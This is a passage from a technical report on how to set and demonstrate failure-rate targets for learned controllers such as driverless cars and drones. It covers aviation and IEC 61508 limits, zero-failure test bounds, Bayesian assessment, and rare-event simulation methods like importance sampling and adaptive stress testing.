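The FAA's guidance also addresses a way averaging can hide danger. Suppose a failure can occur only during landing, with a probability of five in a billion per flight, and the average flight lasts ten hours. Averaged over the whole flight, that is $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA instead tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, which gives $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, five times the limit. Without this rule, adding hours of uneventful cruising would make a landing system look safer. A developer of driverless cars could similarly make a car look safer by adding quiet motorway hours to a record of city driving.

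The rules also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A single neural network with sole control of an aircraft would presumably not meet this requirement, even with an estimated failure rate below $10^{-9}$.

### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, the most widely used scheme is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in factories, chemical plants and similar settings. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the ranges:

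| Level | Systems in continuous use: failure probability per hour | Systems used on demand: failure probability per use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |

The per-use column is for systems that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve. A policy that steers a car acts continuously, so the hourly column applies.

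Engineers account for severity with a risk analysis. They estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety system, then decide how often they could tolerate an accident of that severity. Dividing the tolerable rate by the estimated rate gives the highest failure probability they can accept for the safety system. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and could kill someone, they might tolerate one accident in 5,000 years. The safety system could then fail on at most one use in 5,000, which falls in SIL 3. If the worst result were a bruise, they might tolerate one accident in 50 years, and SIL 1 would be enough. For cases without good numbers, the standard, which the IEC publishes, includes a qualitative method based on a "hazardous event severity matrix".

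HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not let a company claim fewer than $10^{-5}$ failures per hour for an ordinary control system, meaning one not designed as a safety system. Even for the best safety system in continuous use, the limit is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. HSE also puts the chance that a human operator fails to respond correctly at about one in ten, or one in a hundred at best, which limits how much reliability a developer can add by asking a person to take over.

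It is less clear how these numbers apply to a learned policy. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets no numerical targets for software itself. Its targets cover complete safety functions, including hardware, and concern random failures such as a component burning out. The standard classes software faults as systematic, because the same conditions always trigger them. Ladkin does not necessarily accept that distinction, and it seems particularly hard to maintain for learned controllers. If a car hits a pedestrian because its network misread an unusual coat, the failure is systematic by this definition. But the car encounters such coats at random, so the resulting collisions have a rate, as random failures do.

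### What a small rate means for a fleet

A failure rate that would satisfy a single owner can be far too high for a fleet. Suppose a company runs 5,000 driverless cars for 10 hours a day, and each has a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour. The fleet accumulates 50,000 hours a day, so it can expect

$$50{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.05$$

failures per day, or one about every 20 days. A single car would run for 274 years, on average, before its first failure. Its owner could reasonably consider it perfect, while the company has about 18 failures a year to explain.

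The same calculation also works in reverse. The fleet drives about 180 million hours in ten years, so if the company wants at most a 10% chance of any failure in that time, each car's failure rate can be no higher than about $6 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour. This is slightly stricter than the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. At ten decisions a second, it allows a failure probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-14}$ per decision.

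These calculations assume that the cars fail independently. If all 5,000 cars had the failure rates in the ice example and spent a ten-hour day on icy roads, the company could expect 50 failures that day, although its long-run average would be about one every two days.

### A model of accidents over a year of driving

The conversion formula treats every hour as equally dangerous. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model in which the danger changes over time. Its eight states combine whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is moving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it needs to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of people driving on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states.

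In the model, an accident can happen only while there is a hazard. The car may detect the hazard late, or its driving policy may respond badly to a hazard detected in time. A high-speed crash counts as serious and a low-speed one as minor. The model then gives the probability of an accident within any chosen number of hours.

In one set of runs, the car noticed every hazard immediately, so only the driving policy could fail. With a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ during hazards, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, or just over a year of non-stop driving, was above 3%, including about 1.2 percentage points for serious accidents. With a failure rate of $10^{-6}$, the probability of any accident was well below 1%. If the $10^{-5}$ rate had applied at all times, the conversion formula would have given about 9%. The model's figure is lower because the car is in danger only part of the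 time.

Popov and colleagues regard a 3% chance of an accident over 9,100 hours as poor safety, which may be too harsh by their own benchmark. That chance works out at roughly three accidents per million hours, and they put the average for human drivers in Germany at around ten. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the model includes only one type of hazard and leaves out accidents that even a perfect system could not avoid. Still, the same risk gives a very different impression as a probability over a period than as an hourly rate, which is a good reason to convert between them before calling a system safe or unsafe.

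When the researchers also included late detection of hazards as a possible failure, a policy with a tenth of the failure rate reduced the probability of a serious accident by a factor of three instead of ten, from 1.8% to 0.6%. A strict requirement for one component therefore does not guarantee an equally strict result for the whole car.

Nobody has measured the policy failure rates in the model. The researchers chose them to see what would follow, and they say that demonstrating even $10^{-6}$ may be very difficult. They also assume that the rates of moving between states stay constant over the years. The results show how reliable a policy would need to be, and are not a forecast for any particular car.

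### Is one number enough?

Critics of numerical targets have two main complaints. One is that a single probability ignores how bad the failure is. In *A Method to Compare the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, a US Department of Transportation paper, Gavin argues that an assessment needs both the probability of a failure and its consequences. The aviation table largely meets this complaint by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, but the levels are coarse. The FAA counts any failure that kills two or more people as catastrophic, so the same limit covers a crash with two deaths and one with 300.

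Combining probability and severity into one score can hide rare, severe failures, just as an average can. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as managing a database. Their overall reliability score averages measures of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because violations are a "tail phenomenon", and an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score still multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. An agent with one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with four violations of the lowest severity. Setting a separate limit on the probability of violations at each severity level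 would distinguish the two agents.

The other complaint is that a figure such as $10^{-9}$ is falsely precise, because nobody knows the failure rate of a complex machine that accurately. The FAA largely agrees. It describes its limits as "on the order of" the stated values, and for the most serious failures it may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit. It also considers the calculation insufficient by itself, so a calculated probability below $10^{-9}$ does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen.

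This is a good defence of the number as a requirement, since a company can aim for $10^{-9}$ without being able to measure it. It is a weaker defence of the number as an estimate, especially for a learned controller. Aircraft engineers reach such small values by multiplying larger ones. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present at most a thousandth of the time, and a second component fails once in a million hours. Together they cause a catastrophe about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check both figures against service records, but multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider that assumption unproven for separately written programs.

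A neural network with sole control of a car has no separate parts whose failure probabilities can be multiplied, so the only option is to test the whole network. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing for failure rates this low would take far longer than is practical.

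## What testing without failures can prove

If a policy fails on each independent trial with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, as in the previous section. A tester can use this formula to put a limit on an unknown $p$, whether a trial is a decision, a mile or a whole episode. If $p$ were high, a long clean run would be an unlikely piece of luck, so a tester who sees one can reject every value of $p$ that makes it less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

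$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the approximation is good once $n$ is above about 100.

Ten flights without a crash are consistent with a crash probability of up to 26%. A drone that crashes on one flight in four still has a 5.6% chance of completing ten in a row. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about one in 1,000, and after three million it is about one in a million. Policy B in the driving example crashes on one trip in a million, so its developer would need three million trips without a crash to show that the rate is no higher than that.

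The 95% describes the test, not the policy. A policy whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time. A company that tested 20 policies, all exactly at the limit, should expect one to pass.

The test can also fail policies that meet the requirement. Policy B meets a requirement of one crash in a million trips, but it has only a 5% chance of making three million trips without a crash. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true crash rate 28 times lower than the requirement.

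Some industries want 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Showing that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software at Sizewell B, a British power station, which was feasible because an emergency shutdown is a short event that a test rig can repeat. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood says that after a period without failure, the chance of getting through another period of the same length is only about 50%.

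### When some trials fail

A long test often includes a failure or two. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to that case. If $k$ of the $n$ trials failed, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have been just 5% likely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

With $k=0$ this is the earlier formula. The more familiar margin-of-error formula assumes a bell curve and is unreliable when failures are rare. After ten trials with no failures, it gives an estimated failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

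The next table applies the method to a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 trials, at 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 | 118,000 | 1 in 1,180 |

One failure does not disprove the claim, but it makes the required test more than 50% longer. The closer a policy's true failure rate is to the requirement, the longer the test has to be.

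### How far a car would have to drive

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

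Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If the human rate is $\lambda_0$ and the car's true rate is $\lambda$, the distance is

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so proving a small improvement takes far more miles. A car with 20% fewer deaths needs 11 billion miles, and one with 5% fewer needs 215 billion, which would take the same fleet almost 10,000 years.

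Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and for crashes of all kinds:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
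| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large test programme can therefore support claims about injuries and crashes. Those claims do not establish the death rate, since a car could avoid most small collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic, because their calculation treats the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and one study they cite suggests that the statistics omit a large share of crashes.

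The most common objection concerns the size of the fleet. In an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the 400 years that the 100 cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He said 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and driverless fleets have grown since 2016, as a later section describes. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone permits mass operation, whereas Jones's fleet is mass operation. Strigini's reply seems stronger given how the 8.8 billion was calculated. An estimate that precise requires 96 deaths, and a car as dangerous as a human driver would cause that many in 8.8 billion miles. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner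 but cause the same number of deaths.

### Flight hours and bug fixes

The aviation requirement from the previous section, with its mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, is harder still. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure if several copies run at once:

| Copies on test | Expected hours for each copy | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{10}$ | 1,141,550 |
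| 10 | $10^{9}$ | 114,155 |
| 100 | $10^{8}$ | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | $10^{6}$ | 114 |

They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to run three times as long as the table shows to give 95% confidence.

If each bug fixed during testing makes a program more reliable, developers may be able to predict the final version's reliability by extending the trend, without testing it for a million years. Statistical tools that do this are called reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli tried one on six experimental programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed bugs. In the fitted trend, each fix cut that probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

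If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the aviation requirement after 23 fixes. But testers have to find each bug before they can fix it, and the 23rd would appear only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, or once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model helps with the prediction but barely shortens the wait, because the last bug appears nearly as rarely as the failures the requirement allows.

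Real programs may improve more slowly. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one of those hardly changes the failure rate. Common faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them lowers the failure rate less. The latest fix may also have introduced a new fault, and the record of earlier fixes cannot rule that out.

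Growth models serve the more modest purpose of helping a company plan its tests. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) fitted eight of these models to 51 months of Waymo's reports on disengagements, when control passes from the car to the human driver. The reports covered 528 disengagements, enough to compare each model's forecasts with what happened next. In the better forecasts, the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The researchers reject the method for safety claims because an update could sharply raise the failure rate and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

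### A certificate for policies nobody can inspect

Clopper-Pearson bounds need nothing but a count of failures, which suits neural networks. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use them to test policies that a supplier delivers as a sealed program. The buyer can send it observations and receive actions, but cannot see its weights or the reward formula behind them. An episode $\tau$ is a failure, written $F(\tau) = 1$, if

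$$\text{the policy does not achieve the goal,} \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_{t} C(s_t, a_t) > d,$$

where $C$ is the safety cost of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and $d$ is the cost budget. The definition combines the two conditions because a policy could otherwise avoid every violation by ending its episodes early.

The study trained 12 policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three simulated tasks. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run. In the other two, a car and a simpler robot each had to reach a goal. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes in every test setting, and it passed a setting if the 90% confidence upper limit on its failure probability was at most 5%.

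Only two of the 12 passed in the easiest setting, with perfect sensors and motors. Judging them only by finished tasks would have given very different results. One of the four-legged robots completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded its cost budget in 99.8%. Two of the car policies always finished, but exceeded the budget in almost 20% of episodes.

A third car policy failed in 4.6% of episodes and did not pass, because the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.1%. GS and colleagues wanted the limits for all nine settings in a group to hold at once with 90% confidence, so they made each one stricter. If this setting had been the only one tested, the limit would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests a certificate covers.

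The nine settings form a grid of three noise levels on the sensor readings and three on the motor commands. In the main version, the noise was random and its levels were 0%, 5% and 10% of each quantity's range. The simpler robot's best policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and still passed with 10% noise on its motor commands, but it failed in 38.9% of episodes with 5% noise on its sensors. The type of disturbance matters as well as its size. In a separate test with disturbances of at most 6%, the same policy passed at every setting.

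The result also depends on the cost budget. In that separate test, the policy's average upper limit across the nine settings was 3.3% with a budget of 100, 19.9% with a budget of 50, and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

A 5% threshold is far looser than the targets for critical systems. A car that failed on 5% of its trips would have a 51% chance of at least one failure in a week of two trips a day. If an episode lasted an hour, 5% would be 50 million times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. The comparison is a little unfair, since an unfinished task or an exceeded budget need not hurt anyone. But 10,000 episodes could not have supported a much stricter standard, because even a policy with no failures in these tests would have had an upper limit of about one in 2,200 on its failure rate. The method is useful for rejecting bad policies, and here it rejected most of them, but a pass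 is very weak evidence that a policy is safe enough for a road or an aircraft.

GS and colleagues calculate that certifying the 5% threshold takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 77 with one. They suggest saving effort by running more episodes only when certification still looks achievable. But if a tester stops after 45 clean episodes and continues to 77 after one failure, a policy that fails exactly 5% of the time passes in about 14.5% of cases, not 10%. Each further extension adds to the error, so the tester should fix the stopping rule in advance and account for it in the calculation.

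### Adding test miles to earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that nobody knew anything about the system before the test. Strigini and his colleagues object that a car company's engineers will already have simulated the system, analysed its design and probably given it a separate emergency-braking system that they can check by conventional methods. The researchers therefore judge the test miles by how much they add to the confidence that the developer could already justify.

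Bayesian statistics can combine the two. An assessor describes the uncertainty about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But the prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is far more detail than anyone can justify. When the tests produce few or no failures, the details the assessor made up can determine the answer.

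Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The main input is a single statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$", where $\varepsilon$ is the engineers' target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

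For a clean test, the worst prior has only two points. Suppose the assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most $p$, and has prior confidence $\theta$ that it is at most $\varepsilon$, which is lower than $p$. The worst prior places the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the least safe rate that still meets the engineers' goal. It places the rest barely above $p$, where the car is not safe enough but clean miles do the least to reveal it. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is

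$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the human death rate, with an engineering goal of a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

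The test is shorter almost entirely because of the prior. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% moves the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. An assessor who cannot defend the 90% is not justified in using the shorter test. Because the prior is specified only at $\varepsilon$, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the car is safer than $\varepsilon$.

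The conservative method requires many more miles once people have died. Zhao and colleagues considered a record with 43 deaths and a claim of at most 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 6.4 billion miles to support the claim, while the conservative one requires 79 billion. The conservative calculation uses the worst prior, which puts the "safe" failure rate so close to zero that 43 deaths nearly rule it out. This is probably too pessimistic for most real cars, but it stops a company from using a favourable prior to explain away a bad record.

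Strigini acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove this way. He and Littlewood found in 1993 that the flying hours before an airliner's certification add almost no support to a claimed failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour. The Bayesian approach better describes how engineers come to trust a machine, but for a car whose only controller is a neural network, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, where the evidence is weakest.

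### Trials that do not match future use

Both kinds of calculation assume that the test trials resemble the trips, flights or demands to come, so trips without failures on dry roads don't bound the failure probability on ice. Testing each condition in proportion to how often it occurs only partly solves this. If 1% of trips are on icy roads, a representative sample of 3,000 trips includes about 30 icy ones. If all 3,000 are free of failures, the failure probability for an average trip is at most one in 1,000, but on ice it could still be as high as 9.5%.

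The tests available for the original assessment of the Sizewell B software were intensive but did not match the demands the reactor would produce, so they could not support a direct reliability claim. According to Littlewood, the assessors weighed all the evidence informally and accepted a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, although the original requirement was one in 10,000.

The trials must also be independent, and real trips often are not, because hazards cluster. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the reliability an assessor could claim. A simulator can restart each episode from a fresh random state, as CORE-RL's does, but a fleet on real roads cannot.

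A harder test avoids some of this trouble. If testers include each type of difficult situation at least as often as it occurs in ordinary use, and cut back only on the easy ones, a result without failures should also hold for ordinary use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) make this argument in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, and point out that it requires testers to know which situations are difficult. Testers often don't know this for a learned policy.

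### A retrained policy is a new system

Littlewood conservatively advises treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free operation since that fix. Salako and colleagues note that IEC 61508 similarly allows a record of past use to count only for an identical system in identical conditions.

This rule is severe for a controller that changes often. Jones's 100,000 cars would drive about 52 million miles a month. If the company updated the software monthly and restarted the count each time, a month without deaths would show only that the cars cause no more than 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is over five times the human rate.

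Salako and colleagues call the rule too strict because small changes seldom ruin a system and the old record is still relevant. It is hard to decide how much of that record to count. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven the 69 million clean miles described above and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the 69 million the original version needed from scratch. This is because the calculation assumes nothing about the new version except how it compares with the old one, and 80% confidence in that comparison is weaker than 90% confidence in the engineering goal.

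Stranger still, more clean miles on the old version can eventually lower the confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this to how the assumption is worded. An extremely good record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, and an exceptionally safe system is hard to match. The effect disappears if the assessor can make a stronger statement: however safe the old version really was, the new one is no less safe with probability $\phi$. With an unlimited clean record for the old version, the lowest possible confidence in the new one is then

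$$c = \frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{m}}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{m} + (1-\phi)(1-p)^{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of clean trials of the new version. At $m = 0$ this is simply $\phi$. No record of the old version, however long, can guarantee more confidence in an update than the assessor has in the update process.

That confidence depends on the kind of change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop. The new system then fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so a value of $\phi$ close to 1 is reasonable. The same argument doesn't apply to retraining a network, because even one update can turn a working policy into a failing one, as Rahn and colleagues found with simulated robots. A developer who wants to keep using past miles as evidence therefore has a reason to put the safety-critical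 checks in a separate component and leave that component unchanged while the network changes.

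## Finding rare failures in simulation and estimating their probability

Restarting the count of clean trials after every update is less of a problem in a simulator, where a developer can rerun the same test overnight on each new version of a policy and nobody gets hurt when it crashes. Most of the methods in this section save time by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than they are in reality.

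Developers use simulation for two tasks, which *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) calls failure search and risk estimation. Failure search looks for conditions in which the policy fails, so that engineers can study and fix the failure. Risk estimation measures how often failures would happen in normal operation. A search can stop at the first crash, but an estimate has to account for every kind of crash in proportion to its frequency, so a method that is excellent for searching can give a badly wrong estimate.

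### Why plain simulation is slow

Plain simulation, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws each condition as often as it occurs in reality and counts the failures. If the failure probability is $p$, each run adds 1 or 0 to the count, with variance $p(1-p)$. After $N$ runs, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

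If each of $N$ simulation runs fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is $Np$. Estimating $p$ to within 10% takes about 100 failures, which means $10^8$ runs for a one-in-a-million failure. At ten seconds of computing per run, one machine would need about 32 years. For a probability of $10^{-9}$, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of $10^{11}$ runs.

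### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability density of condition $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the policy fails in that condition and 0 otherwise. For any other density $q(x)$, called the proposal,

$$p = \int F(x)\,f(x)\,dx = \int F(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The tester can therefore draw conditions from $q$ and average the failures, giving each one the weight $w(x) = f(x)/q(x)$:

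$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,F(x_i).$$

If the proposal $q$ makes a condition 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every condition in which the policy can fail.

As an example, suppose one number $x$ describes the gust that hits a drone during a flight. It follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the drone crashes if $x$ exceeds 4.75. This happens about once in a million flights. The tester moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 4.75, so that about half of the simulated flights crash. The weight is

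$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.75)^2/2}} = e^{-4.75x + 11.28}.$$

A crash in a gust of 4.75 counts as about 0.000013 of a crash, and one in a gust of 5.75 counts for less than a hundredth of that, because the stronger gust is even rarer in reality.

The number of runs depends on how much the weighted results vary. If $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $z$, the average of the squared results is $e^{4.75^2}\,\bar\Phi(9.5)$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{-12}$. That is 6.4 times $p^2$, so an accuracy of 10% takes

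$$N = \frac{6.4 - 1}{0.1^2} \approx 540$$

runs. Plain simulation would need about 180,000 times as many.

The example is unusually easy because the tester already knew where the crashes were. In theory, the best proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its real frequency. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single run gives the exact answer. But the tester would have to know $p$ to construct that proposal.

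### A precise estimate that is 88 times too low

Now suppose the drone is weaker on its other side and also crashes when $x$ is below −3.75. Gusts in that range have a probability of about $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$, which makes the true crash probability roughly 88 times higher than before. A tester who doesn't know this and centres the proposal at 4.75 would see such a gust about once in $10^{17}$ runs. After 540 runs, the tester would still report a crash probability of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%.

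The method is still correct on average, because the one run in $10^{17}$ would have a weight in the trillions and make up for all the others, but no tester will ever see that run. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The estimate settles near the probability of the failures that the proposal covers. The error calculated from the sample also looks small, so a small error is no evidence that the proposal has covered every kind of failure.

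A tester who knows about both sides can draw half of the runs around each. Another precaution, defensive importance sampling, draws a share of the runs from the real distribution. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how unstable the estimate can become. But this would almost certainly not have exposed the drone's weak side, because only 54 of the 540 runs would have been ordinary flights, and the chance that any of them included a gust below −3.75 is about 0.5%.

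Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a classifier on an initial batch of simulations to find a region containing all the failures and probably some safe conditions too, then estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier makes the estimate too high, which is safer than too low. The guarantee depends on the assumption that any disturbance more extreme than one that causes a failure will also cause a failure. That is reasonable for gusts from one direction, but harder to defend for a neural network, which might brake for a pedestrian who runs into the road and misjudge one who hesitates.

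### Training an adversary to cause failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures by training a second policy, the adversary, to make the controller fail. The adversary controls everything that would normally be random. In an earlier study that Corso and colleagues describe, the adversary moved a pedestrian near a self-driving car and set the errors in the car's sensors.

The adversary receives a reward when the car hits the pedestrian. At each step, it also receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances lower its total. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, these scores add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. The adversary therefore does best by finding the most probable sequence of events that ends in a collision. Without the probability score, it could make the pedestrian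 run into the car's path at an impossible speed.

The result is a scenario that an engineer can replay, but not a failure probability. The adversary also tends to settle on one kind of failure. Corso and colleagues show this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright. The rod can fall to either side, but adaptive stress testing concentrated on one way of failing.

Another difficulty is that some conditions would defeat any controller, so a failure in them says little about the policy. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, faced this with learned policies that manage computer networks. An adversary that only tries to lower the controller's return may find network outages in which no policy could succeed. They therefore reward it for regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return in a scenario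 $e$ and the return of the policy under test:

$$R(e) = J(\pi_e^*; e) - J(\pi; e).$$

Nobody can calculate the best policy $\pi_e^*$ for every scenario, so the researchers substitute the best of several established methods. The substitute can't do better than $\pi_e^*$, so the gap measured in any scenario is a lower bound on the policy's worst avoidable loss.

One of the controllers, Sage, decides how fast a computer sends data. It did 1.7% worse than the reference methods on ordinary recorded network conditions and 63.8% worse in the conditions the adversary found. When bandwidth was high and packets were occasionally lost, it slowed down so much that it sent 94% less data than a conventional method. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, the gap rose from 0.3% to 43.5%. These are losses of performance, not accidents, and the search doesn't show how often these conditions occur.

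### Approaching a failure in stages

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal automatically, without anyone knowing in advance where the failures are. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two cars. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a batch of simulations with conditions drawn from the current proposal.
2. Sort the runs by how close they came to failure.
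3. Set a provisional threshold that the worst 10%, for example, exceed. If that threshold is beyond the real one, use the real one.
4. Adjust the proposal so that it produces conditions like those in the runs past the threshold.

In the last step, the new settings $\theta$ of the proposal are the ones that maximize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_k(x_i)\,w(x_i)\,\log q_\theta(x_i),$$

where $F_k$ is 1 for runs past the provisional threshold. The weights stop the proposal from drifting towards conditions that are extreme but practically impossible.

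In the original drone example, where the drone crashes only in gusts above 4.75, the proposal starts as a bell curve centred on 0. The worst 10% of gusts exceed 1.3, and the centre moves to their average, 1.8. The next two thresholds are 3.0 and 4.6, and the centre moves to 3.3 and then 4.8. After these three rounds, over half of the simulated flights crash.

But a single bell curve cannot be centred on two sides at once. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested the method on an inverted pendulum that failed about twice in 100,000 runs. The final proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The estimates varied by only about 5 percentage points across ten repetitions, so comparing repetitions would not have revealed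 the error.

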